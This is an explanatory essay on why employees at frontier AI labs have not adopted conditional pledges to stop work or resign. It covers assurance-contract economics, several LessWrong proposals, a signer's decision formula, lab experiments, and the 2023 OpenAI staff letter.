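# Why AI lab employees have not widely adopted conditional pledges

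## Conditional pledges and the proposals made to AI lab employees

A conditional pledge is a promise to take a stated action only if a stated number of other people make the same promise. Since at least 2023, people who fear the consequences of advanced artificial intelligence have proposed such pledges to employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Signers would stop work for some months, or resign, once enough colleagues had promised to do the same. As of December 2026, no such pledge is publicly known to have any signers at these companies, even though more than a thousand of their employees have signed an open letter about the pace of AI development and a few have resigned over it.

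Conditional pledges are familiar outside AI, and economists call the general form an assurance contract. Suppose ten households share a private road that needs $800 of repairs, and each values a good road at $100. If every household pays $80, each comes out $20 ahead, but a household that pays alone loses its $80 and still has a bad road. So each household promises to pay $80 only if the other nine promise the same. If only seven sign, nobody pays. Crowdfunding sites that charge backers only when a project reaches its goal use the same rule.

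A pledge's threshold is the number or share of signers at which it binds. In the road example, the threshold is all ten households. Activation is the moment when the pledge's conditions hold and signers must act. A signer is pivotal if the pledge would miss its threshold without them. Pledges written for AI labs sometimes add a red line, an event or company decision that signers agree should trigger the pledged action. The organizer is the person or body responsible for writing the terms, verifying the signers, keeping their names and announcing activation. The signing cost is what a person risks by signing, whether or not the pledge activates, and the activation cost is what they lose by carrying out the promise. In the road example, signing costs nothing and activation costs $80.

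Under an ordinary assurance contract, a household that expects its neighbours to refuse gains nothing by signing, and if all ten reason this way the road stays bad. The economist Alex Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur pays each signer a bonus if the contract fails. If the bonus is $5 and fewer than nine neighbours sign, a household collects $5 by signing and nothing by staying out. If all nine neighbours sign, the household gets a road worth $100 for $80 by signing, and gets nothing by refusing, because the contract then fails. Signing is the better choice in both cases, so in theory everyone signs and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus. This reasoning holds only if the contract needs every household's signature. If nine of the ten were enough, a household that expected all the others to sign would do best by refusing and getting the road for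 free.

### Who works at a frontier lab

The pledge proposals are mostly aimed at the researchers and engineers who make models more capable, but the labs also employ many people who don't work on models. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, used LinkedIn figures from July 28, 2026 to estimate the labs' combined staff at 26,259, including 10,219 at Google and DeepMind. These figures include anyone who lists a lab as an employer. He counted 1,095 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development. That was about 4 percent of staff, though the rate was much higher among well-known researchers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a somewhat higher number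 of signers and noted that they included senior executives.

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that good AI researchers have bargaining power because they are scarce, unlike coffee chain workers, whom an employer can easily replace. He writes that these researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable, so if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. Firing them would also make national news. Wiblin (2026) adds in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that executives fear staff will come to see their employer as the villain, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people.

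Alexander bases his argument on the scarcity of AI researchers and cites no example of a successful strike at a lab. He also thinks the advantage this scarcity gives researchers may be short-lived. If AI systems take over the research that improves AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, the researchers could start to become obsolete as early as 2027.

### A contract to quit, with $500 for failure

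The earliest known proposal is a comment on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The commenter thought that either most people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic do not believe everyone would be better off if all three companies shut down, or most of them do believe it but have failed to coordinate. A contract can help only in the second case, for which the commenter suggested a dominant assurance contract for engineers at a list of major labs. All signers would quit if at least 90 percent of the engineers at each lab signed by the end of 2024. Otherwise, each signer would receive $500.

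The terms include no red line, and the commenter named neither the labs on the list nor a sponsor for the $500 bonus, which would have cost $500,000 for 1,000 signers. A bonus that small probably wouldn't sway anyone on a lab salary. One reason given in the same discussion for the lack of coordination so far was that DeepMind's engineers think DeepMind is more responsible than Meta, OpenAI's think OpenAI is more responsible than both, and Anthropic's rank their own company above the rest, so engineers at each lab think quitting would leave the technology to someone worse. A threshold that applies to every lab at once partly meets this concern, since Anthropic's engineers would leave only if their rivals' engineers left too. But it also lets the least worried workforce block the whole pledge, because nobody quits anywhere if slightly more than a tenth of the engineers at one listed lab refuse.

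The deadline passed without any sign that someone had put up the money or made the offer.

### The May 2026 proposal

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026), published on LessWrong in May, sets out the most detailed scheme. The idea came partly from synthetic biology, where researchers voluntarily agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", a line of research they had pioneered, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. In the AI version, each signer agrees to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the frontier labs sign the same statement. This asks less of signers than resigning would. The proposal does not specify N or K.

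Walking away could mean a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave. It could also mean a walkout against company policy, or coming to the office and refusing to work on anything except safety. The labs on the provisional list were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The plan would begin with a survey asking lab employees whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why. If enough of them found some version acceptable, the organizer would build a secure website where people signed under their real names and proved where they worked. Until activation, the site would keep the names confidential but publish a running tally for each lab under a label such as "Org. A". The tallies would show outsiders how many researchers were prepared to make a real sacrifice and help signers plan for activation as it approached.

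The author expected some benefit even if the pledge failed. A tally that never reached the threshold would still carry more weight than an open letter, because it would count people willing to act. If hardly anyone signed, governments would have evidence that they could not leave the industry to regulate itself. The hope for the tally is reasonable, but a low count could also mean that researchers are afraid, distrust the website, or do not think AI development should stop.

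Signers of this pledge would stop work on the day the last lab reached N signatures, regardless of what the companies were doing at the time. Because the pledge has no red line, it suits people who already believe that a pause now would be worthwhile, but not a researcher who is content to carry on today and would stop only after, say, a serious loss of control over a model.

Setting N as a number rather than a share of staff also makes a large difference. At N = 100, the threshold would be about 1 percent of the staff that LinkedIn shows for Google and DeepMind, which is enough people to attract attention but probably too few to halt much work. As with the 90 percent rule, the pledge cannot take effect until the most reluctant lab on the list reaches the threshold. The author recognised that the Chinese labs might hold it up, and asked readers whether a version without them would be worth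 having.

Other practical questions remained open. The author knew of no risk-free way to confirm that a signer worked at a lab without alerting the employer. The author also thought the survey would need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a partner such as a university. Signers who changed jobs would need a way to withdraw.

The post drew one exchange of comments. One reader estimated that the labs they considered untrustworthy were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need help from inside xAI. The same reader wanted signers to commit to doing safety work as well as to stopping. The author was not in a position to lead the project and had offered it to anyone willing to take it up. No survey or website has publicly followed.

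### A shared resignation contract

Another LessWrong post from 2026 described a researcher who joins a company because of its safety commitments and privately resolves to quit if it abandons them. When the company does abandon them, the researcher finds that one person's threat to leave changes nothing. The author considered a trade union but doubted that it would fit, since American law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and other conditions of employment but not over business strategy, and keeps supervisors out of the unions that do the bargaining.

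The alternative was a single contract in which employees would agree to resign if their company crossed certain red lines. They would tell the employer that the contract existed. The author thought a single text mattered because management can take one contract with many signatures into account more easily than hundreds of slightly different personal vows. A third party would collect the signatures in confidence and tell the employer how many there were. It might also rule on whether the company had crossed a line.

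The post gives a standard for red lines but doesn't list any. A line must be serious enough that people would plausibly give up large sums over it, but must come early enough that mass resignation would still matter. The author expected a company facing such a contract to look for loopholes and keep improving its models without technically crossing a line.

The contract also has no stated threshold. Read literally, the contract would require each signer to resign once the company crossed a line, however few others had signed, so it is not strictly a conditional pledge. The nearest thing to a threshold is a footnote on Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that informs a lawyer of complaints only when more than a set number of people have named the same person. If the contract adopted that rule, it would have both a threshold and a red line, a combination that neither the $500 offer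 nor the May proposal has.

The author admitted that the scheme was probably naive. One reader replied that the post had lowered their opinion of organizing lab employees at all, and another asked whether the author had started organizing. No contract with agreed red lines has appeared since.

### Conditions between companies and between unions

Campaigners have also asked the companies themselves to make a similar conditional commitment. At Stop the AI Race, a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, protesters demanded that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). By September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the company would be willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people at the meeting cited in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with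 our lives’* (2026). However, the companies fear that agreeing with each other to slow down could cause antitrust problems.

In his November post, Alexander suggests that employees make the deal, because deals between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies. In his example, OpenAI's management orders a move to a "looped transformer", a model design that is harder to monitor, and argues that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI does not. Organized staff at OpenAI then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If the answer is yes, both groups can refuse the work, and neither company need fear that the other will build the model first.

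Here the red line is a specific technical decision, and the condition is a promise from one other organization rather than a number of individual signers. Alexander admits that the example may be borderline legal, and that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the design. The two unions are hypothetical, and he does not expect employees to seek official recognition for them. He thinks "concerted activity" would be enough to begin with. This means joint action by employees over working conditions, which US labour law protects within limits.

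### The argument over quitting alone

Alexander opens that post by mentioning a recent argument over his earlier essay "Against SURA", about whether worried employees should quit or stay and fight. SURA, his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is a position he attributes to others and opposes, not a pledge that anyone signs. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him defining it as the view that companies which take the dangers seriously must stop even if their competitors race on, that countries must do the same, and that like-minded employees should quit whatever their role and however their company compares with others. A conditional pledge works the opposite way, since the signer has no obligation until others commit.

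In thezvi's summary, Alexander divides possible futures into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, everything else. He prefers Plan A but does not expect it to happen. Plan C depends heavily on having people inside the companies who care about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Unilateral quitting removes those people. Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25 percent, and the chance of success at more than 90 percent if Plan C is executed very well. If those estimates are right, a concerned researcher who stays is valuable.

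thezvi accepts that one should support a global pause while preparing for its failure. He disputes what follows for individuals. Resignations that raise the alarm plainly work, in his view, and he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help on balance even under Plan C, though he concedes that the direction of the effect is uncertain. He also holds that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, and that the likelihood of someone else building it is no excuse. Some employees have already gone on their own. Jacob Coxon publicly left Anthropic in September 2026, and Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because, as he explained in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper when he thought progress already too fast.

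A threshold would answer only part of Alexander's objection. Nobody would stop work alone, but the first people to sign would presumably be those who worry most, so a pledge with a low threshold would have them stop while their less worried colleagues kept working.

### The position in December 2026

Coxon's departure set off the most intense period of employee organizing so far. According to The Irish Times, a dozen employees told reporters that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had gathered in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some staff pressed their executives for a pause, and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments and encourages those who stay to think about how to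 use their leverage. Two months later, Alexander described the coalition as supporting interested employees and exploring ways to do more.

Neither account mentions a conditional pledge, either in force or still collecting signatures. Alexander's omission is stronger evidence that none existed, because he was in touch with the organizers and was writing about how employees at different labs might bind themselves to act together.

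Employees who fear their employer's reaction have an obvious reason to keep a pledge secret. The May proposal would have published tallies, but a promise among twenty colleagues in an encrypted chat would not appear in public sources. The public record is therefore weak evidence that no pledge exists, but better evidence that none has spread widely. A pledge with hundreds of signers at rival companies would be hard to keep secret, given that a dozen employees were willing to describe their private chats to the press.

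## What a threshold protects a signer from, and what it does not

A researcher at a frontier lab would like her colleagues to stop work together, and she has just received a conditional pledge. Signing may have immediate drawbacks for her. Activation would have greater ones, and her signature may not affect whether it happens. A short formula can be used to compare these considerations.

### The signer's decision

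Let s be the signing cost and c the activation cost, both in dollars. Let B be the most the signer would give up to make the joint action happen, including for the sake of other people. Let a be the chance that the pledge activates if she signs, and q the chance that it activates if she doesn't. Then p = a − q is the chance that she is pivotal.

If she signs, she pays s for certain, and with probability a she also pays c and gets B. Signing is therefore worth a(B − c) − s to her. If she refuses, she pays nothing, but she still gets B with probability q, because everyone benefits from the joint action whether or not they signed. Refusing is worth qB. She does better by signing when

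a(B − c) − s > qB.

Collecting the terms in B on one side gives (a − q)B > s + ac, or

**pB > s + ac.**

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, derived nearly the same rule for people who don't know how much their neighbours value a project. His version pays signers if the contract fails. The rule above leaves out that payment and adds the signing cost.

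Suppose signing exposes an employee to an expected loss of $20,000, stopping work would cost her $500,000, and the pledge has a 10 percent chance of activating if she signs. Her expected cost of signing is $20,000 plus 10 percent of $500,000, or $70,000. If she has a 1 percent chance of being pivotal, she should sign only if B exceeds $7 million. If every member of the pool must sign, the pledge cannot activate without her, so her chance of being pivotal (p) equals the chance of activation (a). If both are 10 percent, B need only exceed $700,000.

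Seven million dollars is a lot for one person to give up, but B includes what she would give up to help strangers. If she thinks the joint action would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, she should expect it to save about 80 million lives on average, and B reaches $7 million if she values each life at nine cents. A researcher who firmly believed this, and weighed money against lives consistently, would sign despite the cost. Few people are that consistent, and plenty of well-paid people who believe a modest donation could save a life don't make one. Still, the costs in this example explain a refusal much better when the researcher doubts that stopping would help than when she is sure it would.

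The rule ignores risk aversion. It treats a 10 percent chance of losing $500,000 as equivalent to losing $50,000, although most people would pay more than $50,000 to avoid the gamble. It also assumes that a non-signer loses nothing. If a stoppage drove down the company's share price, non-signers who owned shares would lose money too, and B would have to be the value of the joint action minus that loss. Finally, the rule leaves out people who think the work is wrong in itself, as thezvi does. They gain something by stopping even if nobody else stops, so they don't need a pledge and may simply resign.

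### What the threshold changes

Without a pledge, stopping work would cost the researcher $500,000 whatever her colleagues did. If stopping had the same 1 percent chance of deciding the outcome, B would have to exceed $50 million. The pledge lowers this to $7 million because she pays the $500,000 only in the one case in ten where enough others have promised to join her.

A threshold protects a signer from acting alone. Tabarrok distinguishes this risk from free riding with the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A resident who works on the dike while the others stay at home loses 100 units of value, and the town floods anyway. If everyone works, each resident gains 900, but a resident who stays at home while the rest build the dike gains 950. The mayor then announces that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the job. A resident who turns up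 when too few others do now loses nothing, but one who stays at home while the others work still gains 950 instead of 900.

The mayor can remove that temptation by requiring everyone to take part for the plan to go ahead. But then, as with the shared road, residents who expect the others to stay away have no reason to turn up. Tabarrok points out that even a small inconvenience in agreeing, such as the walk to the town hall, makes this worse. It gives residents who expect the plan to fail a reason to stay home, and each person who does so confirms the others' pessimism.

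For a lab employee, the walk to the town hall may mean putting her name on a list that her employer could obtain, with her job or her visa at risk. Dividing the rule by a shows how much this matters to the first people who sign:

(p/a)B > s/a + c.

Here p/a is the chance that her signature made the difference, given that the pledge activated. The less likely activation is, the more the signing cost matters relative to the activation cost. A signing cost of $20,000 matters as much as an activation cost of $200,000 when a = 10 percent, and as much as one of $2 million when a = 1 percent. An employee who thinks a pledge will almost certainly never activate therefore has far more reason to worry about her manager seeing the list than about the shares she would lose by stopping work.

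### Letting others sign

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, studied a project that goes ahead if enough people each contribute a fixed amount, with and without a refund if it fails. This resembles a pledge to resign, because each person either resigns or doesn't. They looked for equilibria, situations in which no individual would gain by changing their own choice. With or without the refund, there is an equilibrium in which exactly the required number of people contribute. The refund doesn't remove any of the equilibria in which people make definite choices, including the bad ones. It does raise the expected number of contributors in equilibria where people leave their choice partly to chance, but those equilibria disappear as the group grows large.

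*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) reached a more hopeful result. In its simplest case, residents offer any amount towards a streetlight, and a collector returns the money if the total falls short. Once the paper rules out some implausible strategies, every remaining equilibrium is efficient, meaning the residents buy the streetlight when it is worth more to them than it costs. When the offers exactly cover the price, each contributor knows that the streetlight won't be bought if they give a dollar less.

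This result depends on two conditions that the labs don't meet. The first is that residents can adjust their offers by a dollar, whereas every signer of a pledge commits to the same large sacrifice. The second is that everyone knows how much the light is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and Lipman call that a very strong assumption, though they show that a little uncertainty weakens the result only slightly in the streetlight case. Uncertainty at the labs is probably not small, since an employee may not know whether the person at the next desk wants a pause at all.

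A signer's chance of being pivotal depends on how likely the others are to sign. Suppose a pledge needs 100 signatures from a pool of 1,000 researchers, and each of the other 999 decides independently. If each has a 10 percent chance of signing, the chance that exactly 99 of them sign, so that the remaining researcher's signature decides the outcome, is about 4 percent. If each has an 8 percent chance, it falls to about 0.4 percent, because the pledge will probably fail anyway. At 12 percent it is about 0.5 percent, because the pledge will probably succeed anyway. In that last case a is about 98 percent, and with the costs used above B would have to exceed $100 million. Free riding is therefore most tempting when a pledge looks sure to succeed, and no pledge at a frontier lab has yet been in that position.

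There is some evidence that people respond to these odds. In an experiment by McBride (2003), subjects contributed more when they thought their contribution was more likely to be decisive. He concludes that wider uncertainty about the number of contributors needed will sometimes hinder collective action. A pledge can state its threshold exactly, but nobody knows how many researchers would have to stop before AI development slowed.

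An organizer can make signers more likely to be pivotal by choosing the threshold well. Tabarrok finds that the best threshold is slightly above the number of people expected to sign. Even then, if people's valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the best contract for a large group succeeds only about half the time. This advice is hard to follow at the labs because nobody has surveyed employees to find out how many might sign, and a threshold low enough to be realistic may be too low to stop much work. On the other hand, the model treats a stoppage as either complete or worthless. But the 130th researcher to stop would slow the work a little more, which gives people some reason to sign even when they expect the threshold to be met without them.

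Free riding gets worse in larger groups, but how much worse depends on how many people have to act. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) consider a group of n people who each know only how much they themselves would lose by acting. If the number required grows more slowly than n to the power of two thirds, even a group with no organization can become almost certain to succeed as it grows. If the number grows faster than that, the chance of success falls to zero. A requirement growing at exactly the two-thirds rate would rise from 100 people in a group of 1,000 to about 464 in a group of 10,000, or from 10 percent of the group to less than 5 percent. If the requirement is a fixed share of staff, such as the 90 percent in the earliest proposal, the number required grows in proportion to n, which is too fast.

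But Battaglini and Palfrey also find that organizing helps a great deal in groups of realistic size. Their "volunteer-based organization" asks members whether they are willing to act. If enough volunteer, it randomly picks exactly the number required and asks only them to act; otherwise, nobody acts. This is close to a conditional pledge, and they think the arrangement can work in groups of up to a few thousand members, at least. The frontier labs' workforces are small enough that size alone would not explain why no pledge has succeeded.

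Calling on only the required number also helps make people keep their word, because each volunteer knows that the whole effort fails if she backs out. The proposals for AI labs would instead call on everyone who signed. Under the May 2026 plan, some labs may have far more than N signers by the time the last lab reaches N. A signer at one of those labs could keep working without bringing her lab below the threshold, and colleagues who foresaw this might not expect others to stop either. The rule pB > s + ac assumes that signers keep their promises.

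### Paying people to sign

In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok calls the bonus in his dominant assurance contract "free money" for a donor who expects the others not to donate. If signing has a cost, the bonus isn't free, and his 1998 article notes that it must be larger than that cost.

Paying each signer F if the pledge fails adds (1 − a)F to the left-hand side of the rule. With a 90 percent chance of failure, the $500 offered in the earliest proposal is worth $450 to the signer, against an expected cost of $70,000. The payment would have to be about $77,800 to offset that cost. If 1,000 people signed and the pledge failed, the sponsor would then owe nearly $78 million.

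A smaller payment could work if the pledge needed every signature. A payment over $20,000 would make signing the better choice for a researcher who valued the joint action at more than $520,000, whatever she expected her colleagues to do. But a single refusal would then defeat the pledge and leave the sponsor owing money to everyone who signed. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues more generally that these contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the project above some minimum. Large payments would also attract employees who did not want to stop work and expected never to have to, so the number of signatures would be weak evidence of support for a pause.

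### A laboratory test

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested refunds and failure payments on students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned a random amount, between 20 and 100, that they would receive if the group reached the target, even if they had contributed nothing. They could watch the total and contribute as often as they liked, to this project or to a competing one. Every project was worth far more to the group than it cost.

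When contributors would get only a refund if a project failed, groups funded 74 of 170 projects, or 43.5 percent. Adding a bonus to the refund, worth 20 percent of each person's contribution, raised this to 60.5 percent. When only contributions made in the first minute earned the bonus, groups funded 67.0 percent, but the difference between the two bonus schemes was not statistically significant.

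The failures under the plain refund rule show how pessimism spreads. Groups that failed had raised an average of 129 experimental dollars by the halfway point, compared with 209 in groups that succeeded. Students were also less likely to contribute in the second minute if the others had given little in the first. They had no reason to fear contributing, since they got their money back if the project failed and nobody could punish them for offering it. Even so, they missed the target more often than not. A pledge that is risky to sign would presumably do worse, though lab employees who think that lives are at stake may try harder than students playing for about $26 each.

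Other experiments have produced mixed results on how much a refund helps. According to List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), Bagnoli and McKee confirmed in 1991 that people with a refund guarantee fund projects efficiently. But Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, found in three experiments that a money-back guarantee produced no more cooperation than having no guarantee. Their explanation is partly that people who expect the guarantee to bring in plenty of contributors decide they needn't contribute. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, found that thresholds imposed by the experimenters were "ineffective at best and often counterproductive".

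A "fair share" rule, which required everyone to pay if the effort succeeded, did work for Dawes and colleagues. A pledge can't do this because it binds only the people who sign it, but a government limit on AI development could, since it would apply to every company and employee. So even employees who badly want a slowdown may have good reason to ask for regulation rather than promise to stop work themselves.

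### Hidden willingness

All of these models depend on what people expect their colleagues to do, and those expectations can be badly wrong. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people who each riot once a certain number of others have started. One person needs nobody, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually everyone riots. If someone who needs two others takes the place of the person who needs one, the first person riots alone, even though the two crowds hold almost identical views.

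A conditional pledge is meant to repair this kind of broken chain. Someone who will act only if 60 others do can sign a pledge with a threshold of 61 on the first day. But if signing is risky, she may want to see other people sign before she does, and the chain can break in the same place. A confidential list with a public tally would help if she trusts whoever keeps it. The lack of a pledge is poor evidence that few employees would be willing to join one.

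The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Now Out of Never* (1991) why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People who privately opposed their governments had pretended to support them, so each opponent underestimated how many others there were. Once some protested openly, others found it safer to join, and regimes that had looked secure soon fell. Hidden support of this kind makes *a* in the signer's rule seem lower than it is.

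Kuran's account only partly fits the labs. More than a thousand employees have signed a letter about the pace of AI development, so their concern is public. Their willingness to give up pay or a career may still be hidden, since signing a letter doesn't reveal it.

### Telling the explanations apart

The rule helps to compare explanations for the missing pledges because they change different parts of it, though some change more than one. Large equity holdings, for instance, mostly raise the activation cost, while fear of retaliation mostly raises the signing cost. No pledge is publicly known to have opened for signatures at these companies, so much of the evidence has to come from how employees responded to other requests.

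| Explanation | What it changes in the rule | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Raises c | Employees become more willing to sign once their shares vest or they can sell them | Employees with little equity to lose are just as reluctant |
| Retaliation | Raises s | People who refuse a public pledge sign a confidential one; visa holders sign less often than citizens with the same views | Employees publicly defy their employers in other ways but refuse even a confidential pledge |
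| Disagreement over red lines | Lowers B for any one text, and lowers a because fewer colleagues will accept it | Employees would sign one version but not another | Employees at several labs agree on a red line and still refuse to sign |
| Doubt about impact | Lowers B | People refuse because they expect rivals to carry on, and would sign if those rivals joined | People who think a stoppage would work refuse just as often |
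| Reluctance to act alone | Lowers a, which magnifies the signing cost | Signatures speed up once a tally shows that others have joined | Few people sign even when they expect many colleagues to do so |
| Letting others sign | Lowers p relative to a | Supporters stop signing once success looks likely | Supporters refuse even when they think the pledge will fail without them |
| No trusted organizer | Raises s through fear of leaks, and lowers a through doubt that anyone will verify signers or announce activation | Signatures follow soon after a trusted body opens a pledge | A trusted body opens a pledge and few people sign |

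## What AI lab employees have signed, threatened and voted for instead

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign together in a dispute over who should run the company, not how fast it should develop AI. On Friday, November 17, the board fired Sam Altman and removed his co-founder Greg Brockman as chairman. Brockman and three researchers resigned the same day. On Monday, employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman had his job back by Tuesday night.

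About 500 people initially signed the letter threatening to quit OpenAI unless its board resigned, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), citing people with direct knowledge, reported 747 of 770 employees by the end of the day. Wolfe's *OpenAI Basically Unionizes* (2023) gave 749 of 770 the next morning. Both figures are about 97 percent of staff. An early report of 505 signatures put total staff at 700, which was too low given the later counts.

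The board held out at first, and the Irish Times reported that the directors were ready to test whether employees would really quit. They were also under pressure from investors, some of whom were considering legal action, and from Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, which supported Altman wherever he ended up. In the eventual compromise, Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors the staff wanted gone, kept his seat, and neither Altman nor Brockman returned to the board at that point. Since Altman came back before the signers had to act on their threat, nobody knows how many would have left.

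### Why almost everyone signed

Microsoft had promised on Sunday to hire Altman, Brockman and any of their colleagues who wanted to join them in a new AI research subsidiary. Salesforce's chief executive offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. A signer who quit could therefore expect to do similar work, for similar pay, alongside many of the same people. Employees who pledge to stop AI development can't rely on such offers, because taking the same job elsewhere would defeat the pledge's purpose.

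Many employees also stood to lose money if Altman did not return. They were in the middle of selling shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that his dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Fortune (2023) judged the deal almost certain to fail without him. The sale resumed after he returned, and The Information reported that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders. If OpenAI's 770 employees had been the only sellers, $1 billion would have averaged about $1.3 million each.

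The demand was also simple. The board had already fired Altman, so employees didn't have to agree on what future event would justify leaving, and they would know within days whether the directors had complied. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, thought the board should resign but declined to sign because the letter didn't ask for an independent board to replace it.

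Finally, senior staff openly sided with the employees. Several executives were among the first 500 signers. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had fired Altman, apologised for his part in the decision and signed too.

With so many senior people on one side, employees may have felt that not signing was riskier than signing. Aschenbrenner recalled pressure to sign. OpenAI fired him some months later, shortly before he would have received equity worth close to $1 million. By his account, the company first questioned him about his loyalty and his activity during the board crisis, but told him it was firing him, rather than giving him a warning, because of a security memo he had shared with the board. If employees expected retaliation for refusing, as thezvi points out, many would have signed to protect themselves, and the 97 percent figure would be weak evidence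 of what they believed.

In a Business Insider report relayed by Wccftech, current and former OpenAI employees said that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, that most of their colleagues didn't want to work there and would have lost significant perks, and that some had felt pressure to sign. They may be exaggerating, since they said this after the threat had worked, but the letter did leave signers free to stay. As quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, they wrote only that they "may choose to resign".

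### How a threat differs from a conditional pledge

The OpenAI letter was conditional on the board's answer. It set no threshold for how many colleagues had to sign, which changes a signer's decision.

Let r be the chance that the board gives in if an employee signs, and r₀ the chance if she doesn't. Let V be what Altman's return is worth to her, c the cost of moving to Microsoft, and s the signing cost, as before. If she means to carry out the threat, signing is worth rV − (1 − r)c − s, because she has to leave only if the board refuses. Not signing is worth r₀V. She does better by signing when

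**(r − r₀)V > s + (1 − r)c.**

This resembles the earlier rule for a conditional pledge, pB > s + ac, except that she would have to leave only if the OpenAI letter failed, so each signature made it less likely that anyone would have to. If moving to Microsoft would cost her $200,000 and the board has a 90 percent chance of giving in, her expected cost of leaving is $20,000. With a conditional pledge that had the same activation cost and a 90 percent chance of activation, her expected cost would be $180,000, because each signature on a pledge makes it more likely that everyone who signed will have to stop work.

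A red line would give a pledge some of the same advantage. If enough employees promised to stop work only if their company took a particular step, the company might avoid that step and nobody would have to stop. The May 2026 proposal has no red line, so a company could not avert a stoppage this way.

The rule also suggests that the share sale can't fully explain why 97 percent of employees signed. With hundreds of others signing, one more name was unlikely to have changed the board's mind. If it raised the chance of Altman's return by a tenth of a percentage point, it was worth about $1,300 to someone who stood to make $1.3 million, far less than the $20,000 expected cost of leaving. Someone thinking only of money would have let her colleagues sign and still sold her shares. The sale helps explain why employees wanted Altman back, but loyalty, social pressure and wording that committed nobody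 to leave probably do more to explain why nearly all of them signed.

### Letters that asked for no sacrifice

Seven months later, a much smaller group took a stand on safety. "A Right to Warn", published on June 4, 2024, had 13 signers, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They wanted AI companies to

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
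- support a culture of open criticism;
- promise not to retaliate against employees who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Seven of the 13 signers gave their names, but only five of the 13 still worked at a lab. Four of those five were at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. Even against OpenAI's headcount of 770 the previous November, they were about half of 1 percent of its staff. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, used his name and said he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employers.

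The signers wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation. One of the organizers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already risked his vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. Signing risked the same retaliation that the signers wanted protection from, which may be why so few current employees joined them.

In its reply, reported by Stars and Stripes, OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate" was important but did not commit to the four principles. Sherwood News noted that the company was already removing some of the harsher terms from its agreements after press reports the month before, so that change can't be credited to the letter.

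The fourth demand divided people who shared the signers' worries. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that it would let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement. He feared this would damage the trust that had let lab employees talk publicly about AI's dangers. Two years later, Achiam signed "Pacing the Frontier", which made no such demand.

"We Will Not Be Divided", from February 2026, drew far more signers. The Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models, and Anthropic had refused. In it, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to refuse too, and not to let the government use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organizers verified that signers worked at the two companies but let them remain anonymous publicly.

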